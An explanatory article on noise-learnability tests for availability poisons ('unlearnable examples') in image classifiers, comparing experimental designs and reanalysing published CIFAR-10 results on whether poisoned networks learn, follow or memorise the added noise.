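# Noise-learnability tests for data poisons: whether a network learns the added noise, and what that shows

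## What are these tests, and what question do they answer?

An availability poison is a small change to every image in a training set, with the labels left correct, that makes a neural network trained on the set fail on normal images. Researchers proposed these poisons mainly to protect photographs posted online. Someone could invisibly alter their photographs before posting them, so that a classifier trained on scraped copies would be useless. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave the altered images their most common name, and a whole set of them is called an "unlearnable dataset". Other papers call the poison an availability attack, a generalization attack or a delusive attack.

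CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, classifies about 95% of new photographs correctly after training on the normal version. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on each of seven poisoned versions. These networks classified between 99.97% and 100% of new images correctly when the images carried the poison, but only between 9.60% and 17.21% of clean images, where blind guessing gives 10%. Each network had learned something that applies to new images but barely helps when the poison is absent.

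Noise-learnability tests are used to investigate whether a network trained on poisoned data has learned the added noise. The experimenter shows the network the noise alone, on a picture it wasn't made for, or under a much larger disturbance, and counts how often the network predicts the class the noise was made for.

### Poisons and accuracies

If *x* is an image and δ is the noise, the poisoned image is *x* + δ. The poison budget is the largest change that δ may make to any pixel. It is usually 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues took this figure from research on adversarial examples (images altered so that a trained network misclassifies them), where changes of that size are considered invisible, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) still uses it. A class-wise poison adds the same δ to every image in a class, so CIFAR-10, which has ten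 classes, needs only ten noise patterns. A sample-wise poison adds a separately computed δ to each image.

These tests use several measures of accuracy. Clean test accuracy is the score on normal images held out from training. Poisoned validation accuracy is the score on held-out images that carry the poison. Someone who unknowingly receives a poisoned dataset and sets part of it aside for checking will measure this accuracy, find it close to perfect, and have no reason for suspicion. Noise-only accuracy is the score on the noise without any picture. Clean test accuracy can rise and then collapse during training, so the result depends on when it is measured. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), a network trained on class-wise random noise for 100 passes through the data peaked at 66.58% and ended at 11.64%.

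The poisons that come up most often are these:

- Random(C) gives each class one random pattern in which every pixel value goes up or down by the full budget.
- Region-*k* is a coarser class-wise pattern. It divides the image into *k* patches and gives each patch a single random tint, so Region-4 on CIFAR-10 consists of four squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
- Error-minimising noise lowers a helper network's loss on the image, loss being the measure of error that training reduces. The helper network and the noise take turns at reducing the same loss. It exists in a sample-wise version, Err-min(S), and a class-wise one, Err-min(C).
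- Error-maximising noise raises the loss of a helper network that has already finished training. One variant pushes the helper towards a chosen wrong class.
- NTGA, short for neural tangent generalization attack, seeks the noise that will leave a network with the highest loss on clean images after it has trained on the poisoned ones. Deep networks make that problem intractable, so the method uses a mathematical approximation to training.
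- AR, or autoregressive noise, fills the image with a pattern in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. It needs no helper network.
- CUDA blurs the images with a filter. What it adds depends on the picture, so there is no fixed noise to lift off and present alone, and Zhu and colleagues count it among the attacks that exceed the usual limits on a poison's strength.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list AR as class-wise in their survey, *SoK*, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as sample-wise. Zhu and colleagues' measurements favour the sample-wise classification, because two AR noises from the same class have an average cosine similarity of 0.0012, whereas identical patterns would have a similarity of 1.

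### The hypothesis under test, and its rivals

The usual explanation is that the network learns the noise because it is easier to learn than the content of the picture. In every training image, the noise predicts the label. Training favours the features that reduce the loss fastest, and once the network can predict the labels from the noise, little error remains to make it learn what cats and lorries look like. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) similarly describes the perturbation as making the loss fall faster on shortcut features than on meaningful ones.

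A shortcut here means a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in normal data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. They add in a footnote that other researchers reserve the word for features that fail on data from a different distribution. The distinction matters little for poisons, because a poison changes the training distribution, which puts clean test images outside it.

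Huang and colleagues originally applied the shortcut explanation only to class-wise noise. They saw no explicit link between noise and label in the sample-wise case, and argued instead that error-minimising noise brings the loss on an image close to zero, which leaves the network nothing to learn from that image. Yu and colleagues then found that sample-wise noises also cluster by class, and extended the shortcut explanation to them.

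The explanation combines three claims: the network learns the noise, it learns the noise instead of the picture, and it does so because the noise is easier to learn. The first claim can be true without the second, and the first two can be true without the third.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, dispute that the noise displaces useful features. They argue that networks trained on many of these poisons do learn useful features of the pictures, but that the final layer, which turns features into a class name, uses them poorly. The question is still open. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which presents a poison built with only linear classifiers, maintains that its noise keeps networks from learning useful features.

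Another rival explanation is that error-maximising noise may contain faint but real features of *other* classes, because it comes from a network that has learned to recognise real objects. A cat picture with dog-like noise and the label "cat" would then teach the network to associate dog-like features with cats. The network still learns the noise under this explanation, but the noise does damage because it resembles another class. A meaningless pattern that was equally easy to learn would do a different kind of damage.

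### A four-pixel example

A four-pixel example shows the difference. In class 1, the two halves of each picture match, with pixels (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). In class 2, the halves differ, with pixels (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). No weighted sum of the pixels can separate these classes, because a classifier has to compare the halves. If we add the noise (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) to every picture in class 1 and the same noise with all signs flipped to every picture in class 2, a simple sum is enough. This sum, which we call the checker sum, is the first pixel minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth. Our example network outputs "class 1" when the checker sum is positive and "class 2" when it is negative.

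| Input | Pixels | Checker sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 picture with its noise | 0.83, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77 | +0.12 | class 1 |
| Class 2 picture with its noise | 0.77, 0.83, 0.17, 0.23 | −0.12 | class 2 |
| Class 1 picture, clean | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | coin toss |
| Class 1 noise alone | 0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03 | +0.12 | class 1 |
| Class 2 picture with class 1 noise | 0.83, 0.77, 0.23, 0.17 | +0.12 | class 1 |

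This network reproduces the puzzle: it is perfect on poisoned images and at chance on clean ones. (The trick is not peculiar to four pixels. Zhu and colleagues prove that with enough pixels, random class-wise patterns of this kind almost always make the poisoned set separable by weighted sums.)

A second network might compute the checker sum and also compare the two halves, but give the comparison no weight in its answer. It would give the same answer as the first network on every input. But it has still learned the picture, and someone could recover full accuracy by retraining only its final layer on a few clean images. This is a simplified version of the position Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take.

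For the remaining rival, suppose that the pictures have a faint natural texture: class 1 already carries the checker pattern at a strength of +0.01 and class 2 at −0.01. The poison now adds the opposite texture at 0.03, so the checker sum is −0.08 for poisoned pictures of class 1 and +0.08 for those of class 2. The network learns to assign negative sums to class 1. A clean picture of class 1 has a sum of +0.04, so the network classifies it as class 2. Clean accuracy is 0%, well below chance, while noise-only accuracy is still 100%. A noise-only score therefore can't distinguish a meaningless shortcut from a misleading one, but a clean score clearly below chance is at least a hint that the shortcut is misleading. Some error-maximising poisons produce clean scores below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 8.15% for one of them on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and so a chance level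 of 10%.

### Three designs

Experiments that go under similar descriptions differ in what the network trains on, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Design A trains a network on the poison normally and alters only the test images. The name "noise learnability test" comes from one such experiment, in Appendix D.3 of Zhu and colleagues' December 2023 paper. They tested each poisoned ResNet-18 on seven altered test sets. One contained the noise alone, and two contained the noise with 0.5 added to or subtracted from every pixel. Two more placed the noise on pictures of a different class, with one scored against the noise's label and the other against the picture's. The last two added random disturbances of up to 32/255, four times the poison budget, on top of the noise.

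Only design A tests the poisoned network itself, so it is the one to use for finding out what that network responds to. High scores show that the noise is enough to produce the answer, and the swapped pictures show whether the noise or the picture determines the answer when they conflict. Neither result shows that the network failed to learn from the pictures. In the four-pixel case, a network could multiply the checker sum by five, then add 0.3 if the halves match or subtract 0.3 if they differ. Its noise-only accuracy would be 100%, and the noise would determine its answer in every conflict, since 5 × 0.12 is greater than 0.3. But on clean pictures the checker sum is zero, so the answer would depend only on the comparison of halves, and the network would be right every time. Interpreting design A's scores therefore also requires the clean test accuracy, and even together these measurements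 don't show what the inner layers hold.

Design B alters the data and trains a new network on the result. Zhu and colleagues' detector, the bias-shifting noise test, uses this design. They add a constant such as 0.5 to every pixel of the suspect training images, train a fresh ResNet-18, and declare the set poisoned if accuracy on a held-out part exceeds 70%. A high score shows that the altered set still contains a signal that a fresh network can learn. It doesn't show what any earlier network relied on, because that network plays no part in the experiment. It also doesn't identify the signal. In the four-pixel example, both the checker sum and the comparison of halves survive a constant shift, and a fresh network could use either. Inferring that the surviving signal is the poison requires a comparison with clean data under the same shift, which Zhu and colleagues ran.

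The same paper also conflates A and B. In the version that Zhu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024, the main text cites the appendix for the claim that poisoned data withstand large constant shifts, then immediately presents a table that supports the detector. The table's scores for shifted data are almost identical to those of the freshly trained detector networks. The appendix scores come from networks that never trained on a shifted image, and the constant was added to the noise alone.

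Design C discards the pictures and trains on the noise alone. Yu and colleagues gave each noise the label of its image and fitted two simple models, a linear one and a two-layer network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear version in 2023 with newer poisons. They obtained the noise by subtracting each clean image from its poisoned copy, which requires having the originals. This design measures whether a simple model can learn to predict the label from the noise. It bears on the "because it is easier" part of the hypothesis if the same models are also fitted to the clean pictures, as they were in both papers. But this design doesn't examine a poisoned network either. If a linear model can fit the noise, a ResNet-18 *could* have used it, but design A is needed to test whether it did.

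These experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and most used networks trained from scratch, typically a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* points out that someone who takes images without permission would more realistically fine-tune a pretrained network, and *When Priors Backfire* reports that existing poisons lose their effectiveness on such networks. The near-perfect noise scores in these experiments come from networks that were trained only on the poisoned set.

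## Does a poisoned network follow the noise or the picture?

In an ordinary poisoned image, the noise and the picture indicate the same class, so the network could get the right answer from either. To tell which one it uses, an experimenter can show it the noise alone or add noise made for one class to a picture of another. Zhu and colleagues did both in Appendix D.3.

They poisoned CIFAR-10 with Random(C), Region-4, Region-16, Err-min(S), Err-min(C), NTGA and AR, and trained one ResNet-18 on each version for 100 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, began at 0.1 and fell tenfold at pass 75 and again at pass 90. They also applied standard random cropping and mirroring to the training images, so the noise appeared in slightly different positions.

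The appendix gives one figure for each combination and reports no repeats, but another of its tables gives some idea of how much runs can differ. In that table, a ResNet-18 trained on Region-16 ended at 19.86% accuracy on clean images, against 15.27% in the noise learnability test. A difference of a few points in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence. The scores on the noise alone and on the swapped pictures are so close to 0% or 100% that a difference of that size wouldn't change their meaning.

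### The seven test sets

The text announces eight altered test sets, but it lists seven, and the table of results has columns for seven. Take a held-out image *x* with label *y*, the noise δ that the poison makes for it, and a second picture *x′* with a different label *y′*. The test sets are then:

1. δ alone. The answer that counts as correct is *y*.
2. δ with 0.5 added to every pixel. Correct answer: *y*.
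3. δ with 0.5 subtracted from every pixel. Correct answer: *y*.
4. δ on the picture *x′*. Correct answer: *y*, the noise's class.
5. δ on the picture *x′*. Correct answer: *y′*, the picture's class.
6. δ plus a random disturbance of either +32/255 or −32/255, with equal probability. Correct answer: *y*.
7. δ plus a random disturbance drawn evenly from the range between −32/255 and +32/255. Correct answer: *y*.

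Only sets 4 and 5 contain a picture. The shifted sets, 2 and 3, place the noise on a flat background, and sets 6 and 7 bury it in random values. (Taken literally, the formulas for sets 6 and 7 draw one random number per image and shift every pixel by it. That can't be what Zhu and colleagues did. A uniform shift of 32/255 is about 0.13, and the same networks scored 100% under shifts of 0.5, yet some of them fell to about 10% on set 6. The disturbance must vary from pixel to pixel.)

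Sets 4 and 5 contain the same kind of image and differ only in which label counts as correct, so a network that scores near 100% on set 4 must score near 0% on set 5. Set 5 is still useful because it shows how often a network that doesn't predict the noise's class predicts the picture's class instead of one of the remaining eight.

### The noise without a picture

The table gives the percentage of images on which each network's answer counted as correct. "Swapped" refers to sets 4 and 5.

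| Poison | Clean images | Noise alone | Swapped, noise's class | Swapped, picture's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random(C) | 10.46 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| Region-4 | 17.21 | 100.0 | 99.87 | 0.01 |
| Region-16 | 15.27 | 99.99 | 99.94 | 0.02 |
| Err-min(S) | 10.00 | 99.98 | 99.91 | 0.00 |
| Err-min(C) | 9.60 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| NTGA | 10.10 | 99.98 | 99.80 | 0.06 |
| AR | 13.63 | 100.0 | 99.53 | 0.18 |

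An image of noise alone is almost black, with pixel values between about −0.03 and +0.03, whereas a photograph can't have negative values. The training data contained nothing like it. The networks still assigned at least 99.98% of these images to the noise's class. Compared with ordinary poisoned images, removing the picture never lowered this rate by more than 0.01 percentage points. The noise was enough by itself, but the scores are too close to 100% to show whether the picture also helped.

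Appendix D.3 has no row for a network trained on clean CIFAR-10, which would have been a natural control. This hardly matters for Random(C), the region poisons and AR, because a random draw or a fixed rule produces their noise without using any picture, so a clean network would have no basis for matching it to classes. Err-min and NTGA noise is computed from the actual pictures, so it could in principle contain traces of real cats or lorries that a clean network would also recognise. But the networks trained on these poisons scored only 9.60% to 10.10% on clean photographs. If they had been picking up natural features from such faint noise, they should have recognised the same features in the photographs.

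### Noise from one class on a picture from another

When the noise is on a blank background, the network has nothing else to classify by. A swapped image adds a competing picture, such as a photograph of a lorry with the noise for cats on top. A person can recognise the lorry as easily as without the noise.

On the swapped images, the seven poisoned networks predicted the noise's class 99.53% to 100% of the time and the picture's class 0% to 0.18% of the time. A network that used only the picture, and classified it as accurately as a clean ResNet-18, would predict the picture's class about 95% of the time and the noise's class almost never. Random guessing would match each class about 10% of the time.

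The way the test set was built can explain a score of 0%, which is well below chance. Zhu and colleagues always drew the picture from a different class than the noise, so a network that always predicts the noise's class is always wrong about the picture. This is a simpler explanation than that the network identifies the lorry and avoids predicting its class.

In the few cases where the networks didn't predict the noise's class, they chose the picture's class more often than expected by chance. The AR network predicted a class other than the noise's on 0.47% of swapped images. If those predictions had been spread evenly among the other nine classes, it would have chosen the picture's class on about 0.05% of all swapped images, but it did so on 0.18%. For NTGA, the figure was 0.06%, compared with about 0.02% for an even spread. On a test set of 10,000 images, these percentages amount to 18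 images and 6, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the picture occasionally influenced the prediction.

The 0% scores also confirm that this experiment belongs to design A, in which the poisoned network stays unchanged. If Zhu and colleagues had instead trained a new network on the swapped images, with the picture's class as the label, it would probably have scored well, because the pictures are intact apart from the faint noise. Even if it learned nothing from the pictures, it would score above zero. The noise always comes from a class other than the correct one, so it rules out one class in ten, and guessing among the other nine gives 11.1%. To score 0.00%, a network must already predict the class the noise came from, and it must have learned to do so from data in which the noise and the label agreed.

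### The same swap with blurs and single pixels

All seven poisons add a pattern to the picture. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) reports a swap test that also covers two poisons of a different kind. One is CUDA, which on CIFAR-10 uses ten randomly generated blur filters, one for each class. Because CUDA blurs the picture instead of adding a pattern, a noise-only test is impossible, but the experimenter can still blur a cat with the filter for dogs.

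The other is the one-pixel shortcut, from *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It changes a single pixel per image, at the same position and to the same value throughout a class. The method looks for a position and value that differ strongly and consistently from the original pixels there. The pixel changes by far more than 8/255. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average largest change of 0.68 for this poison and 0.54 for CUDA, against 0.03 for the four-region noise.

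They trained a ResNet-18 on each poison for 60 passes, then gave the clean test images the perturbation (the blur, pixel or noise) for their own class, for the next class in the dataset's order, or for a class drawn at random. In CIFAR-10, for example, the next class after aeroplanes is cars. They always counted the picture's own class as correct.

| Perturbation on the test picture | CUDA | One-pixel | AR | Region-4 |
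|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own class | 93.17 | 86.33 | 100 | 99.99 |
| The next class | 6.38 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A random class | 14.88 | 12.41 | 10.40 | 10.42 |

In both papers, networks given AR or Region-4 pictures with the wrong noise almost never predicted the picture's class, despite the different training schedules. Kim and Sandoval-Segura didn't report how often their networks predicted the *noise's* class, so their next-class row shows only that the networks didn't follow the picture. Zhu and colleagues did report this for AR and Region-4. For CUDA and the one-pixel shortcut, some of the wrong predictions could be of a third class.

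For the row with random classes, Kim and Sandoval-Segura predicted 10% accuracy for a network that follows the perturbation perfectly. With ten classes, a randomly chosen perturbation matches the picture one time in ten, and the network is right only then. A network that had learned nothing would also score 10%, so this row can't distinguish the two. The first two rows can, because a guessing network would still score 10% on them, while one that follows the perturbation would not.

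The row does serve as a check on the other two. If the next class is typical of the wrong classes, the expected score is

0.1 × (score with own class) + 0.9 × (score with next class).

For CUDA this gives 15.06%, close to the 14.88% that Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured. It gives 10.0% for AR and 10.2% for Region-4, also close. For the one-pixel shortcut it gives only 9.4%, compared with a measured 12.41%. Chance variation in how often the perturbation matches is only about 0.3 points on 10,000 images, too small to explain the gap. To score 12.41%, the one-pixel network must have predicted the picture's class on about 4.2% of pictures with a wrong pixel, averaged over all nine wrong classes. That is higher than the 0.86% for the next class, which makes the pixel look more dominant than it was.

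The two perturbations that changed a pixel the most thus had the least influence on the network's predictions. Even with the correct pixel, the network gave the correct answer only 86.33% of the time. One possible reason is that ordinary photographs sometimes contain another class's cue by accident, such as a very bright or dark pixel in the relevant position. Natural pictures also differ in sharpness, which might make CUDA's cue less reliable in a similar way. A full-image pattern such as AR noise is much less likely to appear by chance.

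### A poison that fails the test

In January 2026, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reported a swap test on a newer set of poisons, including its own, PIL. The test added noises from the poisoned training set to other pictures at random, using training pictures in one version and clean test pictures in the other, and counted the noise's class as correct. Because the pairing was random, the noise and the picture had the same class in about a tenth of the images. A network that ignored the noise and always classified the picture correctly would therefore score about 10%.

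On test pictures, the AR network predicted the noise's class 99.52% of the time, almost exactly the figure Zhu and colleagues found. The PIL network did so 96.36% of the time. The NTGA network did so 88.49% of the time, clearly below the 99.80% in the earlier paper, even though the newer test was slightly easier. The newer paper's NTGA network also had higher clean accuracy, about 30% compared with 10% in the earlier paper. Both papers trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes from the same initial learning rate, but their learning-rate schedules and other training options differed. How strongly a network follows the noise evidently varies between versions of nominally the same experiment.

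Robust error-minimising noise, or REM, gave a very different result. It is a variant of error-minimising noise whose helper network undergoes adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool it. This is meant to keep the poison working even when someone uses adversarial training as a defence. A ResNet-18 trained on REM predicted the noise's class on only 17.97% of swapped test pictures and 17.71% of swapped training pictures. About a tenth of the images had noise from the picture's own class, and the network's accuracy on those isn't known, so it followed the noise on somewhere between 9% and 20% of the test pictures where the noise and picture came from different classes.

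The REM network got only 23.24% accuracy on clean test images and 20.02% on the clean versions of its own training pictures, so it hadn't simply learned the pictures. It also did poorly when the noise was moved to another picture. One explanation for both results is that REM noise works in combination with the particular picture it was made for, perhaps by altering features that are already there. Moving the noise would then destroy the cue. The network would still have learned something that the poison put into the data, but not a pattern that transfers to other pictures.

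Zhu and colleagues include this poison, which they call RobustEM, and error-maximising noise in their tables on detection and clean accuracy, but neither is among the seven poisons in Appendix D.3. The appendix's scores of nearly 100% therefore exclude the one known exception. A swap test on error-maximising noise would also be interesting, because a clean network and the poisoned one might assign the same noise to different classes.

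### When the picture loses

Appendix D.3 opens with the claim that networks trained on these data learn "the features of poisons rather than the original images". Kim and Sandoval-Segura likewise take their results to suggest that the networks learned a perturbation "as opposed to any useful features from data". A swap test can't establish either claim, because it shows only which cue determines the prediction when both are present at their usual strength. The four-pixel network used both cues, and its predictions would also have followed the noise every time.

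In Kim and Sandoval-Segura's figures for CUDA, the network named the picture's class 6.38% of the time when the blur was wrong, which is below chance. But a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA scored 23.25% on clean pictures, more than twice the chance level, so it had learned something about the pictures that the misleading blur hid. The NTGA network in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* followed the noise on 88.49% of swapped images and still classified about 30% of clean images correctly. Scores this far above chance are hard to explain if the networks learned nothing from the pictures.

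*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) used pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes and gave each class a fixed mask of random noise, but added the mask to only 30% of the training images. The network had to learn from the pictures to classify the other 70%. The paper tested it on "congruent" images with their own class's mask, "incongruent" images with the other class's mask, and "neutral" images without a mask. A network could follow the mask on every incongruent image and still do well on the neutral ones, so a low incongruent score alone doesn't show that it learned nothing about the pictures.

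An availability poison puts noise on every training image, so training pushes the network less toward using the pictures than it did in that experiment. Other measurements are needed to show whether the network learns from them anyway. One would be to repeat the swap with the noise at a half or a quarter of its strength and see when the predictions start to follow the picture. Clean accuracy is the end point of that series, with the noise at zero. In Appendix D.3 it lies between 9.60% and 17.21%, so in most of these networks the picture had little influence on the final answer even with no noise present. This is stronger evidence that the networks don't follow the picture than the 0% on swapped images, though both results concern only the final answer.

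## Has the network learned the noise or only memorised it?

The poisoned networks in Zhu and colleagues' Appendix D.3 almost always followed the noise. A network could do this by learning something that all the noises of a class have in common, and it would then also classify new noises correctly. It could instead memorise each training noise with its label, but then its accuracy on new noises would be no better than chance. Both networks would score 100% on the training set, so telling them apart requires noise that was not used in training.

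### Why training accuracy proves little

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after giving every image a random label unrelated to its content. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 9.78% on test images. A plain network with a single hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.34% in training and 10.61% on test images. They used the same settings as for ordinary training, and fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

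Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels that matched the dataset's mean and variance. The networks fitted these without error too, and started fitting them sooner than they did real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images may be easier to tell apart than photographs from the same category. So a network can reach 100% training accuracy on pure noise unrelated to the labels.

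The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can assign any labels to *n* images of *d* values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so 103,072 parameters are enough.

This affects how to interpret one of Zhu and colleagues' detectors, which trains a small model on a suspect dataset and declares the dataset poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. With a linear model the reasoning is fairly safe, because the model can't memorise 50,000 images; it fitted only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. The other version uses a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units, six times as many as the network that fitted random labels. It fitted only 57.33% of the clean images despite having the capacity to memorise the rest, so the training procedure must have limited its accuracy. A longer or less restricted run might raise accuracy on clean data above 70%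 too.

Networks seem to learn patterns that real photographs share, rather than memorising each photograph separately. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times from different starting points, for a single pass through the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. On random images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. This is because examples that fit a shared pattern are easier to learn, and random images share no pattern.

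They also found that enlarging the training set increased the time needed to fit noise much more than the time needed to fit real data. A network that memorises has to store each additional image separately, whereas one that has found the rule learns little from another example. Researchers could run both checks on a poisoned training set without needing any held-out noise.

One measurement by Zhu and colleagues is evidence against memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on noise have more images close to a decision boundary, where a small change alters the predicted class, which suggests an intricate function. Zhu and colleagues blended pairs of images and compared the network's output on each blend with the same blend of its outputs on the two original images. The mean squared difference was 0.0189 for a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for one trained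 on Err-min(C), so the poisoned network behaved more like a linear model than the clean one. However, the two papers used different measures, and Err-min(C) is class-wise, which makes it the least likely poison to require memorisation.

Later studies show that memorisation depends on the training procedure as well as the network's size. *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on partly random labels with cross-entropy eventually "flipped" to fitting the random labels, while those trained with a different loss never did. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and Zhu and colleagues used it. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that the earlier random-label studies left out data augmentation, such as random cropping and mirroring. The networks in Appendix D.3 were trained with augmentation, so the earlier results show that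 memorisation is possible in principle but not how much to expect in those networks.

The basic finding has held up. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it was surprising. If networks could represent only simple rules, they should have made errors on training data with random labels, but they made errors only on the test set.

### Random noise as a control

Suppose an experimenter generates a separate random noise δ for every image, without looking at its label *y*. The labels remain correct for the pictures, but the noise carries no information about them. A large network could memorise all 50,000 noises. For a new noise, its chance of naming the right class is

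P(*f*(δ) = *y*) = Σₖ P(*f*(δ) = *k*) × P(*y* = *k*) = Σₖ P(*f*(δ) = *k*) × 1/10 = 1/10,

where *f*(δ) is the network's answer and *k* runs over the ten classes. The first step uses only the independence of δ and *y*. The result therefore holds for every network, whatever its size and however long it trained.

Now suppose the experimenter generates just ten random patterns, one for each class. The pixels are as random as before, but all the images in a class share the same pattern. A "new" noise for the cat class is therefore the same pattern that was added to all 5,000 training cats. If the network classifies the ten patterns correctly during training, it also does so afterwards, and its score on new noise is 100%.

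A noise test needs the first case as a control. Its expected score follows from the calculation above, so we learn little about networks by running it, but it does check the experiment. A score well above 10% would mean something had gone wrong, for instance that the noise generator depended on the label or that the "new" noises had been in the training set. Appendix D.3 includes Random(C) but no poison with independent random noise for each image.

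The swap test in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reused training noises, so a network that had memorised them individually could in principle have passed. But the test's AR score almost exactly matched the one in Appendix D.3, where the noise belonged to held-out images. If memorising individual noises had helped much, the score with reused noises should have been higher.

The calculation covers noise without pictures. A poisoned training set also contains pictures, and the network seems to learn from those instead of memorising the noise. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AR noise, cites earlier results in which a ResNet-18 trained with independent random noise on every image still reached about 90% clean test accuracy. When all images in a class shared one random pattern, accuracy fell to about 10%.

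### Six kinds of noise

Huang and colleagues ran a broader version of this comparison in 2021. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random, error-maximising and error-minimising noise, each in a sample-wise and a class-wise form, and measured clean test accuracy. The random noise took values between −8/255 and +8/255.

| Noise | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The network still learned the pictures | Accuracy collapsed after about 15 passes |
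| Error-maximising | The network still learned the pictures | Accuracy peaked at about 50%, then collapsed |
| Error-minimising | 19.93% | 16.42% |

All three class-wise noises, optimised or not, did damage by the end of training, but among the sample-wise noises, only error-minimising noise did. Huang and colleagues explained this exception without appealing to a link between noise and label. Yu and colleagues later found that sample-wise noises cluster by class.

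Sample-wise error-maximising noise failed as a poison in Huang and colleagues' experiments but worked in later ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on such a poison and its test accuracy ended at 7.19%, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite 6.25% for the strongest version they knew of in 2022. Huang and colleagues had computed their noise in 20 steps, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 250 for their own copy of the poison. The early failure may therefore have been due more to weak noise than to the type of noise.

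Clean accuracy is also only an indirect measure of whether the network has learned the noise. It measures how well the network still recognises pictures, and it could fall for several reasons. No entry in the table measures how well a network classifies new noise.

### Where the held-out noise comes from

Holding out noise achieves very little for a class-wise poison, because all ten patterns appear in training. A lookup table with ten entries could classify them, so there is almost no difference between memorising the noise and learning it. A score of 100% doesn't show that the network could recognise a new noise of the same kind, because no such noise exists.

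Sample-wise poisons do have new noises, but the experimenter has to know a test image's label to add the right one. Preparing a test image ordinarily doesn't involve its label. In the four-pixel example, the experimenter must know whether a picture belongs to class 1 or class 2 before choosing the sign of the checker pattern.

For error-minimising noise, the label enters the calculation at every step. Huang and colleagues update the image by the rule

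*x*′ ← clip(*x*′ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(*f*′(*x*′), *y*))).

Here *f*′ is the helper network, L is its loss for the true label *y*, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The rule moves every pixel in the direction that makes the helper more confident in *y*, and the clipping keeps the total change within the poison budget. After enough steps, the noise encodes the label in a form the helper can detect. To make noise for a held-out image this way, the experimenter has to supply the image's true label.

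This doesn't make the test circular. The poisoned network receives only pixels and must recover the label from them, which a network that had merely memorised its training noises couldn't do. But it does mean that the 99.99% the Err-min(S) network scored on poisoned validation images shows only that it can classify images by noise from this particular source, not that it could classify a photograph nobody had labelled beforehand.

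A useful check would be to compute the noise for a cat picture using the label "lorry". If the poisoned network then outputs "lorry", that output came from the label the experimenter supplied, not from traces of the cat.

This matters more for some papers and poisons than for others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use the label only to choose a rule, then generate each AR noise from fresh random values without using the picture. A held-out AR noise therefore shares only its rule with the training noises. Err-min(S) noise depends on both the picture and the label.

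Zhu and colleagues write the noise for a held-out image as ε(*x*) and say the images come from the "test set (or validation set)". For Err-min(S), they may either have computed new noise for CIFAR-10's separate test images or have set aside part of a dataset they had already poisoned. In the second case, the same optimisation, with the same changing helper, would have produced both the training noise and the held-out noise. The network would still have to generalise to noises it hadn't seen, but these would be more similar to the training noises than noises from a fresh run would be.

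### How similar are noises from the same class?

If a network generalises to new sample-wise noise, the noises of a class must have something in common. Zhu and colleagues looked for this similarity with two measures. The first, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two noises regardless of their strength. It is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites, and they averaged it over 10,000 randomly sampled images. The second, KL divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are the same. To compute it, they treated the noises as samples from a multi-dimensional bell curve.

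| Noise | Cosine, same class | Cosine, different classes | KL, same class | KL, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, separate for each image | 0.0000 | −0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Err-min(S) | 0.1232 | 0.0024 | 0.0000 | 0.9961 |
| Error-maximising | 0.0253 | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 0.0314 |
| NTGA | 0.7757 | 0.2317 | 0.0000 | 1.7677 |
| AR | 0.0012 | −0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0353 |

NTGA is nominally sample-wise, but its noises are close to class-wise. They are also fairly similar across classes, so part of the pattern is common to the whole dataset and can't help tell the classes apart.

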